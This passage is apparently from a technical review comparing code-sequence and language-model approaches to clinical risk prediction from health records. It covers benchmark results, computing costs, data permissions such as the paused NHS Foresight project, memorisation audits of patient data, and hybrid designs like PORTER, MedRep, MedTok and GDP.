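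None of the eight was MIMIC. The threshold for counting a model as contaminated was also low. The model only had to do significantly better than random guessing on the original table, and general knowledge of which values tend to go together might be enough for that.

This line of work makes tEHR's experiments harder to interpret. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reviews tests of language models on tables and cites the finding that the contamination effect appears when a table has meaningful names, and that performance falls to near chance without them. A model that remembered MIMIC would recognise it by its words. Replacing those words with identifiers would remove the benefit of memory along with the medical meaning, so the drop in AUROC could come from either loss.

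Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for tEHR's results, though. Mistral-7B did poorly on all four tasks without training, which would be surprising if it had memorised these patients' outcomes. Continued pretraining can also lead to memorisation, and *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models adapted to medical data memorise much more of it than models do in general domains. This can't have inflated tEHR's scores, because Gupta and colleagues split the data by patient and kept the test patients out of both training stages.

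None of these studies tested whether the Mistral and Qwen models behind tEHR were trained on MIMIC text. Private records avoid this problem, and Gupta and colleagues also ran tEHR on a private dataset from British general practices, which contains more than 241,000 distinct codes. The task was to predict pancreatic cancer 12 months ahead. They report that tEHR did best there too, but give no scores. They left CLMBR-T-base out of the comparison because they found no mapping from the British codes to its vocabulary.

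## Who can build and run each kind of model

The two approaches usually differ by a few hundredths in AUROC, but far more in the records and computers a hospital needs to use them. The table compares four ways to obtain a model. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor (GPU) running for an hour.

| Approach | Patient records for pretraining | Computing for training | Computing per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
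| Code-sequence model from scratch | 2.57 million patients for CLMBR-T-base, 118 million for Epic's first models | From 2 GPU-hours (EveryQuery) to roughly 10,000 (Epic) | About 0.007 GPU-seconds (CLMBR-T-base) |
| Another hospital's code-sequence model, adapted | 116,000 to 160,000 local patients | 58% to 70% faster than from scratch | The same |
| Unchanged language model with a linear probe | None | Only the probe | About 0.5 GPU-seconds per outcome |
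| Language model with continued pretraining (tEHR) | 291,702 patients | 111 GPU-hours for the first outcome | About 0.3 seconds |

### The cost of each prediction

Hegselmann and colleagues timed their models on the same eight Nvidia H200 processors. CLMBR-T-base encoded the EHRSHOT benchmark in 6 minutes and 4 seconds. Qwen3-Embedding-8B took 21 hours and 49 minutes, about 216 times as long.

Part of this gap comes from the task-specific instructions, which nearly tripled the number of inputs the language model encoded. If CLMBR-T-base encoded each record only once per prediction time, it needed 0.007 GPU-seconds per input, while the language model needed 0.54, a ratio of about 75. The language model is also much larger and processes longer inputs.

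The difference in speed hardly matters for one patient at discharge. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, half a second of computing costs about 0.05 cents, and predicting 15 outcomes costs less than a cent. The difference matters when a health system wants new risk estimates for all its patients every night. The next table applies the two speeds to larger jobs, at the same assumed price and with records as long as Stanford's.

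| Job | CLMBR-T-base | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million patients, one outcome | 2 GPU-hours, $6 | 150 GPU-hours, $450 |
| 1 million patients, 15 outcomes | 2 GPU-hours, $6 | 2,250 GPU-hours, $6,800 |
| 57 million people (England), one outcome | 114 GPU-hours, $340 | 8,570 GPU-hours, $25,700 |

At $6,800 a night, the job costs about $2.5 million a year and keeps 94 processors busy around the clock. The computing load was also heavy in the UK Biobank experiment, which used shorter records. Encoding 387,464 people for a single outcome took the eight processors 4 hours and 47 minutes, so all 25 outcomes would take about five days.

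A hospital could cut these costs substantially. A generic instruction lowers accuracy slightly but lets the hospital use one embedding per patient for every outcome, which brings the nightly cost for a million patients back to $450. Limiting the input to 4,096 tokens, the length at which the language model did best, would save up to half of that. Most patients have no new entries on a given day, so the hospital could also encode only the records that changed. If 30,000 of the million changed, this would cost about $200 a night, even with 15 separate instructions.

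Code-sequence models can also take a lot of computation to run. A model that estimates risks by simulating a patient's future generates each simulation one token at a time, so 60 simulations of 100 tokens each take 6,000 tokens per patient. Epic's largest early model does this with a billion parameters, seven times as many as CLMBR-T-base.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. At Epoch's rate, the $6,800 nightly bill would fall to about $520 after one year and $40 after two.

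That calculation is optimistic for health records, because the estimates are for the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score, and the price of running one particular model falls more slowly. To get the full saving, a hospital would have to keep switching to smaller, newer models and refit and recheck every classifier each time, since embeddings from two models aren't interchangeable. In the Stanford comparison, the smallest Qwen model was well behind the largest. Cheaper processors also make CLMBR-T-base cheaper to run, so the ratio between the two models' costs may stay large even when the language model's cost no longer matters to a hospital's budget.

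### Records are scarcer than computers

Waxler and colleagues report that training their billion-parameter code-sequence model took 14 billion trillion operations. An H200 GPU performs at most about 1,000 trillion a second, and training typically achieves well under that. At 40% of the maximum, the run takes about 10,000 GPU-hours, or $30,000 at the assumed price. This estimate leaves out trial runs, staff and data preparation. Many hospital groups could still pay for the computing, but very few have 118 million patients.

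Three kinds of organisation hold records on a large scale. The first is the software vendor. Epic supplies 43.7% of the American market for acute-care hospital records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Its Cosmos database covers more than 320 million patients and 23 billion encounters. Epic links each patient's records across health systems, so a stroke treated in one hospital and a prescription from another appear in the same history. A council elected by the participating health systems governs the database.

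National health services can also build models trained on medical codes. England's covers almost the whole population, including people who rarely go to hospital. Large hospital systems such as Stanford, Columbia and Toronto's children's hospital, with between two and five million patients each, can train models of CLMBR-T-base's size. A smaller hospital can use one of these models if the model's owner shares it, as Stanford did, but it may first have to do a lot of work mapping its codes to the model's vocabulary. Hegselmann and colleagues spent about two weeks matching UK Biobank's codes to CLMBR-T-base's vocabulary and still lost three quarters of the events.

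Start-ups have money but must obtain health records. *Ortet Launches with $500M from Thoreau to Build Frontier AI Lab* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Ortet has secured its own cluster of processors to train health models from scratch and also plans to build proprietary data networks.

A general language model avoids this problem. Hegselmann and colleagues ran Qwen3-Embedding-8B on the computing cluster of Charité, Berlin's university hospital.

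### Foresight and the limits of permission

An organisation that holds health records doesn't necessarily have permission to train a model on them. Foresight is a generative model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained on the de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says the data contain more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. The researchers worked inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, and neither the data nor the trained model may leave it. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data, the model or its outputs.

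*NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that the project, Foresight, used Llama 2, Meta's open language model. However, Foresight learned from a population's sequence of medical events, so it needed as many records as a code-sequence model.

In June 2025, NHS England paused the Foresight project after the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had told it about this use of general practitioners' data (Digital Health, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). General practices had supplied the data for research on Covid-19. NHS England presented Foresight as a way to predict health outcomes after the pandemic, but the researchers also hoped to extend it beyond Covid-19.

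The campaign group medConfidential (2025) then complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. It argued that NHS England had not shown it met its own obligations when it decided to allow the processing. The only published entry that might cover Foresight dated from 2020, three years before the project began, and did not describe it.

The ICO has published no ruling. In September 2025, it answered a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight but withheld part of the information, according to *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). NHS England's page, last edited in July 2025, lists the project as paused, and there is no public sign of a restart. Foresight therefore never reached patients. The dispute was about permission rather than a known leak or a failure of accuracy.

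Similar restrictions affect other research. Hegselmann and colleagues used only the UK Biobank general practice records that the government's Covid-era notice on patient information did not cover.

### Patients a model may have memorised

A model trained on patient records could reveal something about one of those patients. Suppose someone knows that Ruth takes lisinopril and went to an emergency department with high potassium. They enter these events, and the model continues with a diagnosis of depression from her real record. Removing names doesn't prevent this, because a few dated events can identify a person.

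However, it is hard to tell whether a model has memorized a patient's record or is predicting well, because a useful model should predict depression for some patients whose records were not in its training data.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, ran six tests on EHRMamba2, a code-sequence model. They chose it partly because it was trained on the public MIMIC-IV records, so they could check its output against known training patients. Outsiders can't do this with CLMBR-T-base or Epic's models.

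In one test, researchers removed all codes directly related to an infectious disease, a mental illness or substance abuse from the prompt and checked whether the model still produced such a diagnosis. Given only age, the model predicted these diagnoses with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.62, and it never produced one in more than 30% of a patient's simulated futures. Given the first 50 codes of a record, its AUROCs rose to 0.72 to 0.75, and 387 predictions passed the 30% threshold.

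This rise doesn't prove memorisation, since more information should also help with new patients. For one patient with a very low count of CD8 immune cells, the model predicted HIV, a sensible guess. Another prompt described little more than a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and the model included alcohol abuse in 31% of the futures it predicted. The researchers find this suspicious, but drinking commonly causes falls.

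More direct tests found little evidence that the model reveals information about its training patients. It was not significantly more confident about 10,000 records from its training data than about 10,000 others, and classifiers trained on its embeddings identified sensitive diagnoses no better than chance.

*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (November 2026) reports a cleaner comparison. The researchers trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients, then tested it the same way on those records and on records from patients held out of training.

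One test of memorisation used 300 training patients and 300 other patients, all with a diagnosis of depression. For each patient, the model received the shortest opening of the record that no other training patient shared, then generated 20 continuations. At the best stage of training, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others. When asked to reproduce 100 tokens from the middle of a record, the model did better on training patients by at most 0.7 percentage points. The depression test could miss some memorisation, because the short openings contain little information and the diagnosis may come later in the record than the generated text reaches.

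A third test used a canary, an artificial secret planted in the training data. The researchers added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record and trained a second model. Nothing in a patient's medical history predicts the label, so the model could guess it better than chance only if it had memorized it. The AUROC was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the others. The model had retained some information about the labels across the group, but too little to reveal any one patient's label reliably.

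A model trained on only 1,000 patients until it overfitted had an AUROC of 1.000 for the training patients' labels, which shows that the test detects strong memorisation. A small clinic that trains a large model on its own patients risks the same kind of memorisation.

Epic's risk should be lower on average, though no outside test has confirmed this. Its largest early model has about 8 parameters per training patient, compared with 217 for the model in the MIMIC-IV audit and 49,500 for the overfitted model. Its training also covered the data about 11 times. The audited model's training had covered its data roughly 500 times by its best stage, if every training batch was full. Epic (2026) states that its models contain no identifiable personal information.

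However, a model may have memorised some patients' records even if an attack performs poorly on average, as *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) points out. All four generators it compares have reported results from a test of whether an attacker can tell who was in the training data, but the tests differ too much to rank the generators. People over 85 and people with rare diagnoses need separate tests because their records are easier to recognise and an average can hide their greater risk.

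### Patient text at an outside provider

A language model that a hospital uses without further training can't reveal the hospital's patients from memory unless their records were in the model's original training text. The main risk comes from sending records to a company that runs the model. Ruth's record, written out as text, contains her diagnosis, drug, test results and the time between her visits, and the hospital sends it again for every new prediction. The hospital depends on the company's security and on the contract's limits on storing and reusing the text.

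A hospital can avoid sending patient records to an outside provider by downloading an open model, but it then has to buy or rent processors. A design like GRASP also avoids sending records, because it needs the provider only for the descriptions of codes. A hospital that asks GPT-5 mini to summarise each patient's record, as Demirel and colleagues did with research data, has to send the records to the provider.

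Continued pretraining and fine-tuning bring back the risk of memorisation, and free-text notes can contain names and unusual personal details that a list of codes leaves out. The test on the smaller Osler model covered only whether it recalled whole passages, so it can't rule out subtler leaks.

### What has reached hospitals

Epic's pooled records inform care, but mostly without a code-sequence model. One tool, Look-Alikes, finds patients similar to a doctor's own, and doctors used it 25,000 times in the year before August 2026. Another shows how similar patients responded to different treatments and is used at nearly 60 organisations. Both were already in use when Epic published its first code-sequence models in 2025.

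Those models, now called Curiosity, are at an earlier stage. Epic announced that researchers at participating organisations could try them in a virtual laboratory from February 2026, and TechTarget reports that they gained access that month. Epic promised to evaluate each use separately before bringing it into daily work. Fierce Healthcare reported that by August, 20 organisations were helping to validate Curiosity and Epic planned to build it into its record software in March 2027.

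Yale researchers, some of whom had also worked on Epic's first paper, ran one of these evaluations. They tested Curiosity on 3,000 patients who had gone home from an emergency department after treatment for abdominal pain. It was better than a conventional model at predicting who would return and need admission, and it also predicted the whole sequence of later care more accurately. The study did not measure whether the predictions helped patients.

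Text-based models are much more widely used, but for summarising patients' records rather than predicting risk. More than 300 organisations use Epic's assistant for this. In a survey by Epic, 68% of users said that summaries including notes from other organisations had shown them information they would otherwise have missed. Success at summarising is weak evidence that a model can predict well, because a doctor can check a summary against the record but can't check a predicted risk until the outcome is known.

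*Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (2023) comes closest to a live test of prediction. Jiang and colleagues pretrained a small language model on notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and ran it on about 29,000 discharges as they happened. Its AUROC for readmission was 0.787, close to its result on past patients, but the trial did not change anyone's care.

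No published trial has tested what happens when doctors act on either kind of model's predictions from coded records, so it is unknown whether a code-sequence model or a general language model would lead to fewer deaths or readmissions.

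## Designs that combine codes and language

CLMBR-T-base takes in one token per event but can process only the codes in its vocabulary, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B can process any description but needs about ten times as many tokens. When Hegselmann and colleagues joined the two models' finished embeddings, the average AUROC on EHRSHOT rose from 0.769 to 0.788, but a hospital that copies this has to run both models. Other designs build language into a single system and differ mainly in where they add it.

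| Where language enters | Model input for Ruth's six events | How often the language model runs |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding of each code | Six embeddings, one per event | Once per description |
| Continued pretraining on written-out timelines | About 60 tokens of text | For every patient |
| A vocabulary shared between code systems | Tokens from one common list, whatever the code system | Once per code |
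| A language model that receives a code model's output | Embeddings from the code model, often with notes | For every patient |

### How PORTER represents an event

PORTER belongs in the first row, and its developers tested it with unusually good controls. It represents each event as a short phrase, such as "Measurement: Potassium [Moles/volume] in Serum or Plasma" for Ruth's potassium test. BioLORD, a text encoder with 109 million parameters, turns each phrase into an embedding of 768 numbers. BioLORD's developers trained it to give a medical concept's name an embedding close to that of its definition. Guo and colleagues left its weights unchanged and stored its output in a table, so the encoder runs once for each of the 19,686 descriptions in the standardised Toronto data, however many patients have the event.

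The measured value takes a separate route. If the laboratory's reference range is known, PORTER computes the position of the value v within it:

s = (v − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

For a potassium of 6.0 mmol/L and a reference range of 3.5 to 5.0, s is 2.5 / 1.5 = 1.67. The lower limit gives 0 and the upper limit gives 1, so 1.67 means that the result exceeds the upper limit by two thirds of the range's width. Ruth's 4.2 in March becomes 0.47 and her 5.8 in September becomes 1.53. A life-threatening 7.5 becomes 2.67, which distinguishes it from 5.8, whereas CLMBR-T-base probably represents both the same way. The scale stops at −2 and 3, so PORTER can't distinguish between potassium results above 8.0.

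When the reference range is missing, PORTER uses log(1 + |v|) / 7 instead. This works much less well for potassium, because a normal result of 4.2 and a dangerous one of 6.0 end up close together, at 0.24 and 0.28. The model also receives three yes-or-no indicators showing whether the event has a value and which of the two scales applies.

A small network turns these four numbers into two lists, γ and β, which adjust the embedding of the description:

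h_fused = (1 + γ) ⊙ h_text + β

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. For example, if an embedding has only two numbers, h_text = (0.5, −0.2), γ = (0.4, 0) and β = (0.1, 0.3) give (0.8, 0.1). Every potassium result starts from the same embedding, and its value then changes that embedding. Events without a value, such as Ruth's electrocardiogram, keep the embedding of their description.

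PORTER's transformer, which has 116 million parameters, then learns from the sequence of events, which are positioned by the patient's age in days. Guo and colleagues pretrained it on the records of 2.1 million patients at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children to predict the next event from a closed list of tokens, with test results sorted into ten bins. They then discarded the layer that made these predictions and fitted a linear probe for each outcome. PORTER can therefore take in events that it never saw in pretraining, but it couldn't simulate a patient's future with them.

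### What PORTER gained from language

Guo and colleagues built a fixed-vocabulary version of PORTER with the same transformer, pretraining data and training schedule, so that only the input differs. They also built versions with other text encoders, and one that represents each description by a fixed list of random numbers. This last version can still recognise a repeated description but has no information about its meaning.

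They tested the models on 74 tasks at the Toronto hospital, using admissions from after the training period. In a second test, they kept the same patients and outcomes but named the events in the hospital's own terminology instead of the OMOP standard. This imitates a common problem, in which a model developed on cleaned-up data has to run on a live hospital feed that uses different names. The third test used 36 tasks from MIMIC. The table gives average AUROCs.

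| Model | Toronto | Toronto, events renamed | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORTER with BioLORD | 0.884 | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| PORTER with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.881 | 0.840 | 0.825 |
| PORTER with random embeddings | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| Fixed-vocabulary twin | 0.884 | cannot run | 0.810 |
| Fixed vocabulary, pretrained on the target data | 0.884 | 0.873 | 0.848 |
| Text embeddings of the whole record | 0.863 | not tested | not tested |

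At the home hospital, PORTER and its twin tied, and the random version was only 0.005 behind. A transformer trained on 220 million events can evidently learn what most of them imply without their names. Gupta and colleagues likewise found a small or negative effect when they gave a code model embeddings from a language model at the start of pretraining. PORTER did beat its twin there when there were few labelled examples.

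Renaming the events lowered AUROC to 0.780 with random embeddings and 0.848 with PORTER, so most of the value of language in this study lies in recognising a known event under a new name. Guo and colleagues also measured the distance between the model's representations of each pair of test patients under the two naming systems. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.61 with BioLORD and 0.27 with random embeddings, and the four encoders ranked in the same order on this measure as on AUROC.

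For the renaming result, the paper reports that PORTER recovers 97.1% of the AUROC of a model trained on the hospital's own names (0.848 divided by 0.873). Measured from the chance level of 0.5, PORTER recovers about 93% (0.348 of 0.373). The choice of measure matters more for the random embeddings, which recover 89% on the paper's measure and 75% when measured from chance.

The transfer also requires labelled local data, because the researchers trained new linear probes on labelled patients in each setting. A hospital without labels could not use PORTER this way. The new probes probably explain how random embeddings could still reach 0.780. The values, their reference ranges and the timing of events also stayed the same.

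The results on MIMIC are more modest. PORTER kept all the events and its fixed-vocabulary twin dropped 69% of them, yet PORTER beat the twin by only 0.013. The random version also kept all the events but did no better than the twin, so the extra events help only if the model represents something of their meaning. PORTER closed about a third of the gap between its twin and a model pretrained on MIMIC itself. The remaining gap of 0.025 may have little to do with vocabulary, because the Toronto patients are children and the MIMIC patients are adults.

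PORTER's treatment of numbers mattered about as much as its treatment of words. Removing the values lowered the AUROC on MIMIC from 0.823 to 0.804. Writing the values, units and reference ranges into the descriptions lowered it to 0.801, so the written numbers did not help the encoder there. On data from its training site, written values helped slightly, with an AUROC of 0.880 compared with 0.873 without values. The tEHR experiments also showed a gain from written values, so a small frozen encoder may be worse at using them than a language model with further training on health records.

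### Against text embeddings

PORTER beat the text embeddings on 69 of the 74 Toronto tasks, but the fixed-vocabulary version of PORTER had the same average. The lead of 0.021 therefore comes from pretraining on the hospital's own records and is little evidence that adding language to codes helps. The text model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, had no such pretraining. It also received up to 8,192 tokens per record, although Hegselmann and colleagues had found that it did best with 4,096.

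Guo and colleagues estimate that the text embeddings needed 329 times as much computation as PORTER across all tasks, including PORTER's pretraining. The text embeddings needed less computation only when there were fewer than about 256 admissions per task. Most of the difference comes from encoding each record again for each of the 74 task-specific instructions. With one generic instruction, a hospital would need only two embeddings per admission, one on the first day and one before discharge to predict readmission. The ratio would then shrink to about nine if the tasks cover similar numbers of admissions.

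The study has no count-based model, so it doesn't show whether PORTER would beat boosted trees at any of these hospitals. PORTER also depends on readable descriptions. A laboratory that records its potassium test only as "K-SER" would give BioLORD very little information, and somebody would have to write out the name first.

### Adding the links between codes

Besides a description of each code, OMOP and other public catalogues record which concepts are parts or relatives of others, and several groups add these links to the embeddings.

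Hospitals that move to OMOP can still use different codes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *MedRep* that aspirin 100 mg can appear as a tablet, a capsule, an oral solution or a particular company's tablet, each with its own number. MIMIC-IV uses 26,894 OMOP concepts and Seoul National University Hospital uses 31,053, but they share only 8,032. For a model with the MIMIC-IV vocabulary, 36% of the entries in Seoul and 19% of those in EHRSHOT are unknown.

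MedRep builds an embedding for 1.8 million OMOP concepts in three steps:

1. GPT-4o mini writes a short clinical description of each concept, because the names alone contain little information.
2. A smaller language model learns from these descriptions and turns each one into an embedding.
3. A graph neural network, which updates each concept's embedding using those of the concepts linked to it, adds the relationships from OMOP. A penalty keeps the result close to the original text embedding, so that linked concepts don't all become alike.

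The embeddings then replace the input table of an ordinary code-sequence model and stay frozen while the rest of the model learns. During training, MedRep also swaps random codes in each patient's record for close neighbours, so that the model learns to handle unfamiliar codes in place of familiar ones. Ruth's lisinopril 10 mg might become another strength of the same drug.

Swapping concepts with similar embeddings during training could do harm with test results. MedRep sorts results into ten bins and adds the bin number to the concept's name, so "potassium, bin 9" and "potassium, bin 0" differ by a single digit. If their embeddings are close, training may replace a dangerously high result with a low one. Unlike PORTER, MedRep doesn't scale a test's embedding by the test's value.

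The MedRep study trained four existing types of model on MIMIC-IV to predict death, a long stay and readmission. It then applied the complete predictors to EHRSHOT and the Seoul data without further training, which is a harder test than PORTER's, where new linear probes were allowed. The study reports that the models kept more of their accuracy at the other two hospitals with MedRep than without it. Calibration would still need local data, because in the study's datasets readmission follows 2.1% of stays in MIMIC-IV, 9.5% in EHRSHOT and 7.6% in Seoul.

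It isn't clear how much ontology relationships add to the descriptions. *Semantic Models Improve EHR Risk Transfer* reports that adding them made no material difference in the GRASP study. Biomedical embedding methods also gave gains similar to those from OpenAI's general one.

In the master's thesis *Efficient contextual embeddings to improve the transferability of disease trajectory projections* (Aalto University), Burian (2025) trained a small text encoder to give related codes from different systems similar embeddings, then added it to Delphi, a generative model that simulates disease histories. When transferred from British to Finnish data, the combined model did better than the original Delphi because it could also use codes that were absent from the training vocabularies.

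### One vocabulary for several code systems

In PORTER and MedRep, every concept has its own embedding. Other designs represent each code as a combination of tokens from a limited shared set, much as a language model breaks rare words into common pieces.

MedTok, which Su, Messica and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Medical Code Tokenizer*, developed, covers 617,490 codes from eight systems. For each code, one encoder processes the description and another processes the code's neighbourhood in a biomedical knowledge graph, a network that links diseases, drugs and other concepts. MedTok then compares the resulting embeddings with a codebook, a learned list of N vectors, and picks the K nearest entries:

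tokens(e) = the K entries C_i with the smallest distance ‖e − C_i‖

One part of the codebook is for information from the text, another for information from the graph, and a third for what the two have in common. The SNOMED and ICD-9 codes for Ruth's hypertension have similar descriptions and neighbours in the graph, so they should receive mostly the same tokens, and a model could apply what it learned about one to the other.

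Su and colleagues replaced the tokens of five existing models with MedTok's and kept the rest of each model. The average AUPRC rose by 11.30% on EHRSHOT but by less than half as much on the Boston data, with gains of 4.78% on MIMIC-IV and 4.10% on MIMIC-III. These figures appear to be percentage points. The gains varied widely between models and tasks, as these AUPRCs on MIMIC-IV from *Multimodal Medical Code Tokenizer* show:

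| Model and task | Original tokens | MedTok |
|---|---|---|
| ETHOS, death | 0.282 | 0.412 |
| ETHOS, readmission within 15 days | 0.648 | 0.690 |
| ETHOS, drug recommendation | 0.131 | 0.240 |
| GT-BEHRT, death | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| GT-BEHRT, readmission within 15 days | 0.586 | 0.609 |
| GT-BEHRT, drug recommendation | 0.736 | 0.783 |

ETHOS improved greatly, though its starting score on drug recommendation was low. GT-BEHRT, which represents each visit as a graph, predicted deaths on MIMIC-IV so poorly that its AUPRC is probably close to chance with either set of tokens. Its gain on readmission is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.06 to 0.07).

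MedTok should be most useful when a model is used on codes from another hospital, but Kim and colleagues note that its developers did not test this. Its eight coding systems don't include LOINC, so MedTok would not cover Ruth's potassium tests, and their results would have to be given to the model another way.

Newer work gives shared tokens of this kind to a language model. Language models often make mistakes with exact codes, and one remedy is to add a new token for each disease. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) notes that the vocabulary then grows with the number of diagnoses, and instead converts each disease's description and position in the ICD hierarchy into a short sequence of codebook tokens. With three positions and 256 possible tokens at each, 768 tokens can form almost 17 million sequences.

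Hierarchies can also give codes a shared structure without relying much on wording. *SMI* (2026) assigns every diagnosis a five-level path, from a broad category to the full code. Ruth's ICD-9 code would have the path "circulatory diseases, hypertension, essential hypertension, 401, 401.9". If 401.9 is rare in the training data, a model can still learn about it from other codes that share its first three or four levels.

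Developers can also avoid the problem by keeping the list short. *PedsFM* (2026), a model for children's hospitals, has only 510 discrete tokens and takes in measured values as numbers, partly so that other institutions can adopt it more easily. A short list is easy to match, but each hospital still has to convert its data, and rare diagnoses and drugs lose their detail. Hur and colleagues saw the same trade-off between their 48 hand-matched variables and free text. With plenty of local labels and full fine-tuning, both performed nearly as well as models built at a single site, so they think the main advantage of text is that it copes with differences between hospitals and with scarce labels.

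### Teaching a language model to predict the next event

The design in the second row of the table keeps the record as text and trains a general language model on many timelines, as tEHR does. In an earlier version from the company Standard Model Biomedicine, Chen, Pekis and Brown (2025, *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction*) gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models a window of consecutive events as an instruction and trained them to write the next event as the answer. They used rank-16 LoRA and about 200 million events from 1.2 million patients, most of whom had cancer.

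Laboratory results and vital signs are so common that they would dominate this training. Chen and colleagues therefore sampled each type of event in proportion to the square root of its frequency:

p_i = √f_i / Σ √f_j

In a dataset with nine laboratory results for every diagnosis, diagnoses would make up 10% of the training examples without this step and 25% with it. After training, the researchers froze the model, averaged its internal states over the record and fitted a simple classifier.

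The extra training on health records improved predictions of survival after a cancer diagnosis. Across ten combinations of cancer type and stage, the 8-billion-parameter model had an average C-index of 0.760. LLM2Vec-8B, a general embedding model not trained on health records, had 0.734, and an earlier model from Memorial Sloan Kettering, the cancer centre that supplied the test data, had 0.745. The lead over LLM2Vec-8B shrank from 0.054 with 1,000 labelled training examples to 0.009 with 20,000.

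The EHRSHOT results look different. The next table compares AUROCs on the six tasks that predict new diagnoses.

| Task | Next-event model | CLMBR-T-base | Logistic regression on counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.65 | 0.729 | 0.678 |
| Lupus | 0.71 | 0.747 | 0.793 |
| High blood lipids | 0.66 | 0.675 | 0.720 |
| Hypertension | 0.72 | 0.718 | 0.689 |
| Coeliac disease | 0.59 | 0.557 | 0.758 |
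| Pancreatic cancer | 0.82 | 0.813 | 0.856 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.707 | 0.749 |

The next-event model and CLMBR-T-base won three tasks each, and the next-event model's wins were by 0.002, 0.007 and 0.033. Logistic regression on simple counts beat the next-event model on five of the six tasks. These figures don't support the abstract's claim of a 4.6% lead in AUROC over specialised EHR models. They are also noisy. On lupus, which had only 20 positive cases in the test set, the 1-billion-parameter version scored 0.81 and the version eight times its size scored 0.71.

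Part of the reason may be that the model was trained mainly on cancer patients and tested on general patients at Stanford, where CLMBR-T-base was pretrained. Even so, the study supports only the narrow claim that training on timelines improves a language model. The tEHR experiments, which included fine-tuning on tens of thousands of labels, are better evidence that such a model can also outperform the code-sequence models.

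### Joining codes with notes

Codes leave out most of what doctors write, so a natural design uses a code model for the coded events and a language model for the notes, then connects the two.

Sivarajkumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined codes and clinical notes in Generative Deep Patient (GDP), described in *A multimodal generative model for structured and unstructured electronic health records*. A convolutional network and a transformer encode the coded events and measurements. A decoder based on Meta's LLaMA combines these encodings with the notes through cross-attention, which lets one network use relevant parts of another's output. GDP learns to fill in hidden measurements, predict the next time step and write discharge summaries, so the same model can estimate a risk and draft text.

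On MIMIC-IV, GDP identified heart failure patients with an AUROC of 0.923, against 0.779 for CEHR-BERT and 0.64 for CLMBR. For type 2 diabetes, it scored 0.817, against 0.610 for CEHR-BERT. Its lead was smaller for 30-day readmission, at 0.627 against 0.589.

These leads probably overstate the benefit of combining codes and notes. Heart failure and diabetes are chronic, and notes from early in a stay often list them as known conditions, so GDP may partly be finding diagnoses that a doctor has already written down. The comparison models also did unusually badly. On MIMIC-IV readmissions, Gupta and colleagues got 0.708 from CLMBR-T-base with a linear probe and 0.742 from simple counts, both higher than GDP's score, though the two studies chose their patients differently. The ablations, which remove one component at a time, cover the training objectives and the instruction tuning but don't show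 how much the notes contributed.

Two experts compared summaries written by the instruction-tuned GDP and by Med42, a medical language model that received no embeddings from a code model. They rated 200 summaries from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. GDP averaged 4.4 for faithfulness and 4.3 for clinical usefulness, while Med42 averaged 4.0 and 3.8. The version of GDP without instruction tuning predicted outcomes better, so one set of weights may not be ideal for both tasks.

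*LLM4EHR* (Li, Capstick and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only during pretraining, so the hospital doesn't need one to make predictions. The researchers divided each intensive care stay into five-hour windows and wrote a summary of what staff did in each, such as giving furosemide, starting an infusion or changing the oxygen supply. A frozen language model turned these summaries into embeddings. A separate transformer encoded the vital signs and laboratory values from the same windows, and was trained to bring its embedding of each window closer to the embedding of the matching summary and further from those of other summaries.

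The training objective also takes into account how similar the summaries of two windows are according to the language model, so that windows with nearly the same treatment aren't pushed apart. Li and colleagues report better predictions of death, deterioration and remaining length of stay with this guidance than without it on the same kind of data. A new hospital can then adapt the model using only its routine measurements and a few labelled patients.

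They deliberately left out clinical notes because staff often write them hours after the events. A note may therefore not match the measurements around its timestamp, and may not exist yet when a prediction is due. The same objection applies to any design that relies on notes for urgent predictions.

Code embeddings can also be fed directly into a language model. Zitnik Lab's *Embeddings of Clinical Codes Enable Knowledge-Grounded AI in Medicine* describes ClinVec, a set of 153,166 embeddings learned without patient records from a graph that links eight vocabularies. Adding them to language models improved answers to medical questions. Predicting an outcome from a record is a different task, and when Gupta and colleagues tested it directly by feeding event embeddings to Mistral-7B, the predictions scored below those from simple counts.

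### Forecasting a patient's state

Code-sequence models that simulate the future produce one event after another. A world model, a term from robotics, instead predicts how a compact description of the patient's state changes over time and in response to treatment. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models*, built one called EHR-WM with only 4.39 million parameters. It divides a hospital stay into windows of six hours and encodes the vital signs, laboratory values and demographics of each window as 128 numbers, z_t. The drugs given in the window, grouped into five classes, form the action a_t. The next state is

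z_{t+1} = z_t + F(z_t, a_t) · (z_t − z_{t−1})

where F is a matrix that the model computes from the current state and the drugs. The last change in the patient's state continues into the next window, and the treatment alters its size and direction.

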